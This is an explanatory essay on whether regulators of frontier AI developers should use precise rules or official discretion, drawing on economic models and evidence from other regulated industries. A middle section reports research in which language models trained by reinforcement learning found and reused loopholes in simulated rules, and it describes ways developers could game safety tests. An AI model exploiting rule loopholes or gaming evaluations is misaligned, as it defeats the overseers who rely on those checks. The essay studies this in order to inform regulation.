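# Regulator incentives and the choice between rule-based and discretionary oversight of AI developers

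## What do rules and discretion mean in the oversight of AI developers?

Governments have begun to oversee frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Officials worry mainly that such a model could help someone attack computer networks or make biological or chemical weapons, and increasingly that it could act outside its developer's control. Oversight ranges from voluntary testing agreements to statutes with fines. Every form raises an old question of administrative law about how far a legislature should specify in advance what a company must do, and how much it should leave to officials who judge each case.

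A *rule* is a requirement that the lawmaker spells out in advance, so applying it takes little judgement. A *standard*, which many writers call a principle, states a general aim such as "adequate safeguards", and what it requires is decided only when someone applies it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual example of driving, where a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. For frontier AI, its example of a standard is that systems "should be safe and secure", and its example of a rule is that developers must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. That rule is still fairly loose because it doesn't specify which tests count. The US manual for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes is far more specific, and even covers where to put the handwashing sinks.

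*Discretion* is an official's legal freedom to choose among several decisions in a case. Standards usually give officials discretion, but officials can also have it under rules. For example, a police officer enforcing an exact speed limit may still be free to let a driver off with a warning.

Under *approval regulation*, a company may not release a product, such as a new medicine, until a regulator has seen the required tests and permits the release. *Supervision* is continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can demand inside information and have discretion to act on it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces it to banking, where supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at all levels and look at new products before they reach the market. A supervisor may start with informal advice and, if that fails, delay a launch. Under Wills's proposal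 for AI, a statute would forbid developers to do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. In *judicial review*, a court examines whether a regulator acted within its powers, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, but does not ordinarily decide for itself whether the product is safe.

### Precision, interpretation and what the regulator checks

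The phrase "rules versus discretion" conflates three choices that lawmakers can make separately: how precise to make a requirement, who decides what it leaves open, and what someone then checks.

Precision is a matter of degree, and Schuett and colleagues argue that it belongs to individual requirements, so calling a whole regime "rule-based" oversimplifies it. Precision can also change over time. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards more general ones from the 1990s. Even a seemingly precise numerical threshold can require judgement to apply. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) in training to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that any such threshold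 leaves open, including whether repeated computation counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether the total includes the computation used to produce synthetic training data. Someone has to decide these questions, and a company just below the threshold has a reason to prefer some answers to others.

The firm, an official, a private body or a court may decide what a vague statute requires in practice. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, regulations issued by an agency, and voluntary standards written by technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, with each layer typically more specific than the one before. A vague statute can therefore lead to an exact protocol written by people who were not elected. Some proposals give part of the work to an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body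 licensed by the government to assess a developer's safety measures. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required each developer to submit its own safety plan and take "reasonable care" to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sought damages for harm that followed from a breach, so a court would have made the final decision about what was reasonable.

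SB 1047 also shows that what is checked can vary within one bill. Its safety plan concerned the firm's process, and its claim for damages depended on harm. A regulator can also check how a model behaves when evaluators test it. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to focus often on the developer's procedures and activities, because some dangers, such as an insider sabotaging safety-critical systems, may not show up in any property of a model. But a firm can complete every step and keep perfect records even if the steps do little for safety. Officials need less technical foresight to check for harm, but for a weapon that could kill thousands, that check comes too late.

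A vague law need not give a regulator any discretion. The firm interprets a standard first, because it has to decide how to comply. An official gains discretion only if the law lets the official reject that interpretation. Suppose a statute requires each developer to publish a *safety framework*, a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks, and penalises only a failure to publish the document or to follow it. An official can compare the developer's conduct with the document, but has no ground for objecting that the document is weak. The statute therefore leaves nearly all the freedom to the developer. Schuett and colleagues write that regulators typically have significant discretion under principles. This holds where officials have the power and knowledge to challenge the firm's interpretation, and in the same chapter Schuett and colleagues argue for combining principles with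 close oversight and an urgent build-up of regulatory capacity.

### One duty, written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop frontier models from giving anyone serious help with a biological weapon. It could write a test protocol that requires the developer to put 500 listed requests to the model before release, each in ten listed phrasings designed to get round its refusals, and allows release only if the model refuses at least 99 percent of them. (The figures are invented.) It could instead require "adequate safeguards" against such help. Or it could let an official halt the release of any model that the official judges would give such help.

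| | Test protocol | Duty of "adequate" safeguards | Power to halt release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | Whoever drafts the protocol | The developer at first; an official, a verifier or a court if someone challenges it | The official |
| When | Before the developer tests the model | When the developer designs the safeguards, and again on review, perhaps years later | Shortly before release, or after it if the power extends that far |
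| What a breach looks like | A missing test, or a score below 99 percent | Safeguards weaker than the reviewer thinks adequate | Release in defiance of an order |

Under the protocol, a developer whose model refuses 98.9 percent of the requests is in breach, even if the remaining answers are useless to a weapon-maker. At 99.5 percent the developer complies, even if the model gives real help in a way that no listed request covers. A developer that knows the list can also train the model to refuse exactly those requests. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a stark example of a firm gaming rules. Software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test ran.

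A dispute over "adequate" safeguards would depend on different evidence, such as what other developers had installed, what this developer's own staff had found, and how many legitimate medical or scientific questions a stronger filter would have refused. Competent reviewers could disagree, so the developer has to decide whether to release without knowing how they will judge its safeguards. But it can also use a safeguard that nobody had thought of when the legislature voted.

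When an official has the power to halt a release, a developer commits no breach until the official issues an order. The developer therefore cannot tell from the statute alone whether it will be able to release its model, and has to predict what the official will think. If it challenges the order, the court will examine the official's powers, procedure and reasons, and will consider the biology mostly as part of those reasons.

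If the official does nothing, the developer can release its model under a power to halt but not under approval regulation. An office with too few staff will therefore tend towards *false approval* under a power to halt, letting through products it should have stopped, and towards *false refusal* under approval regulation, holding back products it should have let through. A legislature can also combine the three versions. It could require adequate safeguards, accept the protocol as one way of showing them, and let the official halt a model that passes but still alarms the evaluators.

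### The public bodies that review frontier models

The specialist body in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that all five major US developers took part and that the center still had no permanent legal standing. Its current name uses the term "super intelligence", which Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order does not change the scope of existing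 federal law.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has a separate role under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director sets a classified standard for a model's cyber capabilities and makes the final decision on which models meet it. Participating developers are then to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", a group that includes operators of critical infrastructure. The classified standard may be an exact rule, but the director has a great deal of discretion because the same official writes and applies it. The federation objects that no outsider has the standing and expertise to catch an error.

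A third US body, the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates policy but does not review models. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported its leader's appointment in October, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the body has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal government's role.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models and studies their risks but has no statutory power to block a release. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe a UK government that monitored frontier risks without regulating frontier development, and a successor that had promised such regulation but not yet introduced it. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets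 the Commission demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, with enforcement due from August 2026. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, under interim measures of 2023.

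### Principals, agents and who knows what

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a *principal*, who wants something done, and an *agent*, who does it. Delegation goes wrong when the agent knows more than the principal and has different goals. In AI oversight these relations form a chain. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature gives powers to an agency head, the agency head assigns officials to review models, and those officials try to steer the developer. Knowledge of the models decreases at each step from the developer up to the voters.

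The developer has the training records, the internal test results and models that nobody outside the company has seen. Its knowledge is also incomplete, because capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training, but it learns of them first. According to Wills, one attraction of supervision is that officials could learn about advances a company has not yet made public.

The reviewing official sees what the developer hands over. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a version is a good way to learn what a model can do, but it reveals less about how the safeguards will hold once the public has the model. CAISI's budget is also small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff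 at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

An agency head knows mostly what the reviewers report, and has other duties. In November 2026, for example, CAISSI's acting director also headed its parent institute. Legislators depend on what the agency publishes or tells them, and by August of that year members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on models. Voters know the least. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August, so citizens could not read the terms of the government's testing.

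Regulators sometimes know more than the industry they oversee. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators started with more relevant expertise than the companies, because the US military had developed the technology first. By contrast, private companies developed frontier AI.

A US official answers to both Congress and the president, who may want different things from the same review, so an official who serves one faithfully can look disobedient to the other. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the center would soften its findings in deference to the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money.

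A rule suits a principal who knows little, because compliance is easy to check, but the principal has to write the rule with that limited knowledge. Discretion gives the decision to an official who knows more. That official may also have *career concerns*, an interest in how today's decision affects later jobs, promotion or dismissal, and the agency may suffer *capture*, a systematic bias towards the firms it regulates. Wills thinks this danger is greatest where those firms pay far better than the government does. A standard that leaves the final interpretation to the developer gives the decision to the party that knows the most and has the largest stake in release.

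## When does a precise rule beat an official's judgement?

Writing a precise rule takes work, which is worthwhile only if people use the rule often enough before it goes out of date. Leaving the decision to an official saves that work but exposes the public to the official's mistakes and preferences. Economists have a simple model for each side of this choice, and both give a clear answer given the numbers. For frontier AI the numbers are mostly guesses, so the models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for choosing between a rule and an official's judgement.

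### What it costs to write and use a rule

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. For the disposal of industrial chemicals, a rule would require the lawmaker to study each chemical and list the precautions in advance. A standard, such as a duty to take "reasonable precautions", would leave that work to each company and, later, to an official or a court. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work each time someone uses it.

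Suppose a rule costs 10 units to write and 1 unit per use, and a standard costs 2 to write and 3 per use. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 10 + *n* and the standard 2 + 3*n*. For a single use, the rule costs 11 and the standard 5. After four uses both have cost 14, and from the fifth use on the rule is cheaper. The break-even number of uses is the extra cost of writing the rule (8) divided by the saving per use (2).

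A speed limit passes this test easily because millions of drivers use it every day. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and each releases a few a year. Suppose a testing requirement applies to six releases a year for two years. The standard costs 2 + 3 × 12 = 38. A rule that lasts both years costs 10 + 12 = 22. If the agency has to write a new version after one year, the total is 32, which is still cheaper than the standard. But if new ways of getting round models' refusals make the required testing useless every six months, the agency has to write four versions, and the total rises to 52. On these numbers, precise rules can work for a small industry as long as they stay current for most of a year.

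A developer's staff consult a requirement many times while they design and test a model, not only when they release it, which favours a rule. However, an agency that applies a standard can set a precedent with an early decision, so that the next developer no longer has to guess. Setting the precedent takes about as much work as writing a rule, but the agency does that work only for situations that have actually come up, which saves a lot of effort where nobody can foresee which dangers will appear. The first developer still has to guess how the agency will decide.

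Kaplow argues that how well a law separates harmful from harmless conduct depends on how detailed it is, which he distinguishes from whether its content is set before or after people act. Rules are often criticized for catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct, but a lawmaker can write a rule with many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely. He also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends under a rule, because they can easily find out what it requires before they act. If a developer misreads a standard, a court's later correct interpretation does not make its model any safer.

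The cost comparison works only if the rule and the standard would lead to the same decisions. An agency could save money by leaving an old test in force instead of rewriting it. The test would still be cheap for developers to apply, but some dangerous models would pass it.

### What it costs to get the decision wrong

The delegation model, which goes back to work by the economist Bengt Holmström in the 1970s and 1980s, deals with such errors. Suppose the only decision is how many weeks of safety testing an AI system needs before release. The right number varies between systems, with a mean of ten weeks and a standard deviation of *s*. The legislature wants each system to be tested for the right number of weeks, and its loss is the square of the error, so a miss of four weeks counts four times as much as a miss of two.

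If the legislature fixes ten weeks for every system, its average loss is *s*², the variance of the right number. An official who studies each system can adjust the period, but some uncertainty about the right number remains, with variance *u*². The official may also have a bias *b* and want *b* weeks more or fewer than the legislature would, perhaps because of political pressure or the hope of a job in the industry. The error on any one system is then *b* plus a random miss that averages zero. When the error is squared, the cross term also averages zero, so the average loss is *b*² + *u*². The legislature should delegate when that sum is smaller than *s*².

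| Situation | *s* | *b* | *u* | Loss under the fixed rule | Loss under the official | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased but well-informed official | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | Official |
| Biased and poorly informed official | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 9 | 10.25 | Rule |
| Unbiased but poorly informed official | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 9 | 6.25 | Official |
| Biased but well-informed official, with systems that differ less | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Rule |

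Poor information makes the fixed rule better only when the official is also biased or overestimates what they know. An unbiased official who knows nothing about a particular system can still choose the rule's ten weeks, and any real knowledge lets them improve on that. But an official who treats an unreliable test as conclusive can do worse than the rule even without bias.

The legislature also doesn't know who will hold the office. If one administration's officials want two weeks too few and the next's want two weeks too many, the average bias is zero, but *b*² is 4 in both periods. Political swings therefore weaken the case for discretion even if they balance out over time.

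Squaring the error treats two weeks too many of testing as equally bad as two weeks too few. But if a system might help someone make a biological weapon, too little testing may be far worse than too much. The formula would then understate the harm from a lenient bias and overstate the harm from a strict one. The legislature would also want to fix a period longer than the average.

According to Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, US administrative law has long dealt with the same trade-off between an agency's expertise and its bias. Caputo uses agencies as a precedent for his main interest, which is delegating governance tasks to AI systems. He advises delegating for specific, limited purposes and reviewing what the delegate does. That advice is useful when nobody has measured *b* and *u* for the officials concerned, as is the case for those who review frontier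 models. Field evidence from other agencies can only suggest how large *b* and *u* might be.

### Discretion with a floor and a cap

A legislature can also set a minimum period (a floor), a maximum (a cap) or both, and let the official choose in between. Suppose equal numbers of systems need 6, 10 and 14 weeks of testing. The official can tell them apart perfectly but wants two weeks less testing than the legislature does, and so chooses 4, 8 and 12 weeks, for an average loss of 4. A fixed period of 10 weeks gives a much larger average loss of about 10.7.

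A six-week floor raises the official's shortest period from 4 weeks to 6 and leaves the others unchanged, which cuts the loss to about 2.7. A ten-week floor would be too high, because it would put the simplest systems through four unnecessary weeks and raise the loss to about 6.7.

A cap doesn't restrain this lenient official, and a low cap would shorten the testing of the most dangerous systems even further. Caps help when an official is too cautious. An official who wants two more weeks of testing than the legislature does would choose 8, 12 and 16 weeks, and a cap of 14 weeks reduces the loss from 4 to about 2.7. A legislature that can't predict the direction of the bias can set both a minimum and a cap.

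Setting a floor takes less knowledge than setting a complete rule, because the legislature needs to know only the minimum that any system requires. US constitutional law puts very loose limits on discretion. Caputo explains that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be extremely explicit when it hands over a "major question". The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 are a much tighter limit, and effectively cap the government's testing time before the first release.

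### Officials need a reason to learn

The delegation model takes the official's knowledge as given. In practice, officials have to acquire it, and they have little reason to spend years doing so if a rule or a superior will make the decision anyway. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the formal right to decide from real control over the decision, which often belongs to whoever has the information. In their model, a superior who frequently overrules a subordinate weakens the subordinate's incentive to investigate. Giving the subordinate the formal right to decide strengthens that incentive, but the superior loses some control.

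The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty applied similar reasoning to the civil service in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). In their model, only some officials care about policy, and those officials will invest in expertise if they can expect to keep their jobs and influence policy. A legislature that wants experts may therefore have to accept officials with strong views, so a lower *u* may come with a higher *b*.

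A legislature that judges officials only by what they know today can keep choosing a rule even when discretion would lead them to learn enough to outperform it. Suppose *s* is 3 and the available officials have a bias of 2 and an uncertainty of 2.5. Their loss of 10.25 is higher than the rule's 9, so the legislature chooses the rule, and the officials never learn. If discretion would have led them to reduce their uncertainty to 1, their loss would have fallen to 5.

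Britain's AI Security Institute has built up testing expertise without the power to stop a release, so the argument doesn't show that officials need that power. Some specialists will join a public body to do the research or because they expect ministers and developers to listen to them. But officials whose findings change nothing have less reason to stay, so the theory matters more for keeping expertise than for acquiring it.

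### Officials may not carry out their threats

Discretion can fail even when officials are unbiased and fully informed. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper mainly about economic policy. In one of their examples, a government would prefer nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the sensible choice, and builders who expect this go ahead. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, because the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to follow afterwards.

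The same could happen with a frontier model. Suppose releasing it would bring benefits worth 60 but, without certain safeguards, would also cause expected harm of 40. The safeguards would prevent the harm at a cost of 10, but only if the developer builds them in during training. An official threatens to block any model without them. If the developer finishes the model without the safeguards anyway, releasing it would still give the public a net benefit of 20 and blocking it would give nothing, so a conscientious official allows the release. The developer can foresee this, so it leaves them out and saves the 10.

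A rule that forbids release without the safeguards would lead the developer to install them, for a net benefit of 50. Here the developer chooses its safeguards based on what it expects the official to do. The delegation model doesn't include that response, so it would make full discretion look ideal for this official, whose bias and uncertainty are both zero.

A rule solves this problem only if the government can't easily change it. A legislature faced with a finished and valuable model might grant an exemption, just as the official would have done. Officials can also make their threats credible. The industry has so few developers that an official who blocks one release may convince all of them to believe the next threat. Officials who can intervene before training, as they could under the supervision Wills proposes, can demand safeguards before the developer has spent most of the money.

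### Firms look for gaps in rules

When a rule is precise, a firm can design its product to fall outside it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower data transfer that the restriction didn't cover. The government tightened the limits a year later.

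*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models find loopholes in rules without being told to look for them. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstructed real regulations and contracts as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. One language model read the rules and the scoring scheme and proposed plans, and a second calculated the results of each plan in the simulation. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scored well. Each time a plan exploited a loophole, they patched the rules and continued.

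In the 32 historical systems, the trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes on record. One of its plans for cheap air travel used tricks covered by nine of ten later changes to airline terms, such as booking a connecting flight and leaving the airport at the stopover. When the researchers ran five systems for 100 rounds instead of 10, the best scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes despite the patches. Its later plans often reused an old trick in a form that complied with the wording of the patch. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the final number of loopholes found, probably because a penalty for breaking a rule doesn't deter a plan that complies with it.

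The experiment is better evidence about language models in general than about the effect of this training. Without the training, the same model found 54 percent of the historical loopholes when given the same number of attempts. In 20 systems set in invented worlds, it scored 61 percent untrained and 52 percent trained. The model may have already read about some of the historical loopholes, but that is less likely to explain its results in the invented worlds. The simulation also simplified how institutions work. A language model judged which plans matched a known loophole, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Liu and colleagues regard their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not claim to measure real economic damage.

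Liu and colleagues' main test model, Qwen3-30B, is small by current standards, and frontier developers have far more capable models. An agency can also use the technique defensively. Liu and colleagues suggest searching a draft rule for loopholes before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. They did not test whether an official with discretion would have stopped the plans. Such an official could reject a plan that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. But language models also make it easy to write plausible arguments that a weak safeguard is "adequate", and officials have to answer them.

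Some tests have gaps that better questions can't remove. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who sees only how a company's service performs on a test, and who wants incentives that keep every non-compliant company out of the market and every compliant one in. It proves that such incentives exist only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity, the important condition here, means that any random mixture of failing models must also fail.

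Checklists usually violate this condition. Suppose a service must refuse 90 percent of dangerous biology requests and 90 percent of dangerous cyber requests. Model A refuses all the biology requests but only 82 percent of the cyber requests, and model B does the reverse. Each model fails on its own, but if the developer sends every request to A or B at random, the service refuses 91 percent of both kinds and passes. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can then keep asking until the request reaches A. A regulator that sees only the test results can't distinguish this service from one with a single model that refuses 91 percent of both kinds, so it must either wrongly pass the first or wrongly fail the second. Officials with access to the company could see that it was using two models.

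### Starting with principles and adding rules later

Schuett and colleagues favour combining principles with close oversight as a starting point. They think requirements should probably become more specific over time, and that some could be rules from the start. The proposal fits Kaplow's comparison well. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly and that many safety practices are still new, so precise rules would be expensive to write and soon out of date. They also assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which makes the higher cost of using a standard easier to bear. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

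One objection to principles is that an inexpert regulator can't apply them. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. If officials can't tell whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer replaces them as the decision-maker in the delegation model, with excellent information but a large bias. If *s* is 3, *u* is 0.5 and *b* is 4, the loss is then 16.25, against 9 for the fixed rule, so even a crude rule would be better than a principle that nobody can enforce.

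They reply that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules. This is plausible, because an official can ask a developer to justify its safeguards, compare them with its competitors' and consult outside experts without designing any safeguards. The official also doesn't have to catch every error. If oversight reduces the developer's bias from 4 to 2, the loss falls to 4.25, less than half the loss under the fixed rule.

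Rules also work less well when the legislature is poorly informed. The fixed rule's loss of 9 assumes that the legislature knows the correct average. If it requires eight weeks of testing when the average system needs ten, the squared two-week error adds 4, and the loss rises to 13. The biased and poorly informed official in the table would do better, with a loss of 10.25.

The reply is weakest where officials can't easily check the developer's evidence. Checking a report that a model refuses dangerous requests, for example, takes skilled testers and access to the model. The proposal therefore depends on the close oversight it calls for. If a legislature enacted the principles now but funded the oversight later, developers would be left to judge themselves in the meantime.

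It is less clear that regulation should become more rule-based over time. As safety practice matures, the right requirement should vary less between systems and stay valid for longer, which favours rules, but officials also learn, which favours discretion. Suppose *s* falls from 3 to 2 while *u* falls from 2.5 to 1. The fixed rule's loss falls from 9 to 4. The loss under an official with a bias of 2 falls from 10.25 to 5 and remains higher than the rule's, while the loss under an official with a bias of 1 falls from 7.25 to 2 and remains lower. In this example, the better choice depends on the official's bias and stays the same as experience grows. US nuclear regulation moved from specific requirements towards general ones, so a maturing field need not move towards rules.

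Waiting to write precise rules also creates a time-inconsistency problem. Developers will build products and data centres around whatever interpretation officials accept in the early years, and officials may then hesitate to write a stricter rule that would make those investments worthless. Lawmakers can limit this problem by writing some rules now that don't depend on knowing which safeguards work best. They can specify how quickly a developer must report an incident, which records it must keep and how long before release evaluators get access to a model. Such rules are easy to write, go out of date slowly and give officials information they need to apply the principles.

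## What happened when regulators were given more or less discretion?

Evidence on officials' bias and uncertainty, the two quantities in the delegation model, comes from fields other than AI. Researchers have added factory inspections that the inspectors did not choose, loosened controls on government buyers, and compared the ratings two sets of examiners gave the same banks. Discretion helped in most of these cases. The clearest failures were in banking, where some examiners were lenient towards local banks and a British supervisor paid little attention to a lender about to collapse.

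### Choosing which factories to inspect

The Indian state of Gujarat has precise limits on what factories may release into air and water, but its pollution control board has discretion over which factories to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on 960 plants, conducted with the board's agreement. Half of the plants, chosen at random, received twice the usual number of inspections, and the board had to assign the extra visits at random too. The other half continued to receive between one and two visits a year on average.

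Doubling the inspections had little effect. When the researchers took their own measurements at the end, about 61 percent of readings at the comparison plants were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised that share by less than four percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. The share of readings below twice the limit rose by about one point, so the worst polluters hardly changed, and most of the improvement probably came from plants that had been slightly over the limit.

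The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspection reports came from the experiment, and they treated similar findings alike in both groups. Duflo and colleagues therefore blame poor targeting. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself, and extreme violators are the ones the board pursues. According to the paper's supplement, a reading of more than five times the limit made officials about 16 percentage points less likely to leave a plant alone, compared with about 7 points for a reading of up to twice the limit.

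Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the board targets its visits and estimated it using data from the experiment. In the model, half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those officials expect to be dirtiest may receive ten. Inspections the board assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

The inspectors also used knowledge that was missing from the board's test results when choosing which plants to visit. The researchers never gave the board their final measurements, yet the comparison plants that measured dirtier received more visits over the following year. Plants at five times the limit or more received about 0.7 more visits than plants within it, compared with an average of 1.4 visits. The pattern persisted when the researchers accounted for the board's own recent readings. Inspectors may have relied on complaints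 or on what they had seen on site, neither of which would affect a fixed inspection schedule.

The factor of three comes from simulations that assume the board chooses its visits to cut pollution as much as it can. The experiment itself shows only that random extra visits did little. Duflo and colleagues also find that the board has poor information and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In their simulations, a regulator that knows little does best by concentrating its visits on the few plants that look dirtiest, and one that knows more spreads its visits more widely. The board may therefore be acting sensibly, given how little it knows, when it concentrates heavily on a few plants.

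Gujarat's rules also set a minimum number of inspections. In the year before the experiment, about 40 percent of the plants received fewer visits than required. Setting a minimum for officials' work is effective only if the agency has enough staff to meet it and someone checks that it does.

### Choosing the penalty

Officials in California who enforce limits on water pollution can punish similar violations differently. This may be favouritism, or the officials may know which polluters need a larger penalty before they will comply. Suppose one sewage plant can fix its problem for 5 units of money and another for 20. A fine of 6 is enough for the first plant, but the second needs a fine of 21. A uniform fine of 6 leaves the second plant polluting. A uniform fine of 21 gets both to comply, but the agency may then have to fight the first plant over a large penalty when a small one would have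 worked. (The figures are invented.)

In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira (2021) tried to separate the effects of polluters' compliance costs and regulators' preferences on penalties for similar violations. They used a period when California increased its enforcement, because polluters' responses to tougher enforcement reveal something about their compliance costs. They concentrated on wastewater treatment plants, which accounted for 73 percent of violations. Differences in polluters' costs explained most of the variation in penalties, and differences in regulators' preferences explained much less. An earlier draft estimated that the disparities would shrink by at most 15 percent if the regulator had the same preferences towards every polluter. Taking away the discretion to tailor penalties would make enforcement more expensive and lead some polluters to comply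 less.

Here too, the result depends on a model, because Kang and Silveira had to infer the polluters' true costs and the officials' preferences from violations and penalties. In addition, many wastewater plants belong to local governments, which earn little from breaking the law and can't move elsewhere. A private company with much to gain might spend more on persuading officials that its costs are high.

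The state also has mandatory minimum penalties for some of these violations, but officials can let some small communities spend the money on repairing their treatment plants instead of paying the penalty. In *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*, Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025) found suggestive evidence that these conversions reduced violations. They also argue that standard theories of deterrence neglect political pressure, and that a penalty's effect depends on how closely officials follow the policy as intended.

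### Whether two officials reach the same decision

Researchers can use American bank inspections to measure how much a decision depends on which official makes it, which they can't do with the evidence from Gujarat and California. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and rate each bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). The rotation follows a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor the examiner can choose who comes next.

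Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, they studied examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The rules were identical, but federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. While federal examiners were in charge, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, so the difference between examiners affected how banks behaved, or at least what they disclosed.

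What happened to the banks later suggests that the state examiners were often too lenient. The comparison alone doesn't show this, because the federal examiners could have been too strict. In a 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank was more likely to run into severe trouble later if its state examiners had been lenient compared with the federal ones. Bank failures were also more common in the more lenient states, though this is weaker evidence because those states may have differed in other ways.

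Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in staff and money and to how much weight examiners gave to the local economy. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, and their definition of corruption included officials' hopes of a job in the industry. A state examiner might avoid downgrading a bank because a downgrade would reduce lending to local businesses. This motive is respectable, but in the delegation model it is still a bias if the legislature wanted examiners to consider only the bank's safety.

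Evidence from nursing homes suggests that writing more detailed rules can make such inconsistency worse. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared Australian inspectors, who applied 31 broad standards on matters such as residents' privacy and dignity, with American inspectors, who had more than 500 detailed federal rules. The Australian inspectors were more consistent with one another.

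Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe a reliability paradox, in which efforts to make parts of the law more reliable make the whole less reliable. Suppose there are 500 rules and two inspectors each have time to check only 50 properly. If they choose at random, their lists will have about five rules in common. They may agree on all five and still report different problems in the same home. With 31 standards, both inspectors can consider every one and discuss the doubtful cases with colleagues.

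The comparison is limited because the two countries differed in many ways besides the precision of their rules, including how inspectors worked and how often disputes went to court. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also point out that two inspectors can agree and both be wrong, so consistency doesn't establish accuracy. The number of requirements may matter more than their precision, in which case a short list of precise rules could avoid the paradox.

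### The overseer above the official

Taking discretion away from one official often gives it to another. In Punjab, Pakistan, government offices buy their own pens, paper and other supplies, but auditors must approve the paperwork before the government pays. Although the auditors are there to prevent waste and corruption, they can also demand extra documents or delay approvals, so a buyer may have to accept a worse deal from a supplier willing to wait for payment.

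*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers. Some received more autonomy, some could earn bonuses for getting good value, some got both, and the rest continued as before. The officers with more autonomy had more cash to spend without prior approval, and auditors could ask them only for documents on a fixed list. The officers thus gained discretion partly because a precise rule restricted the auditors.

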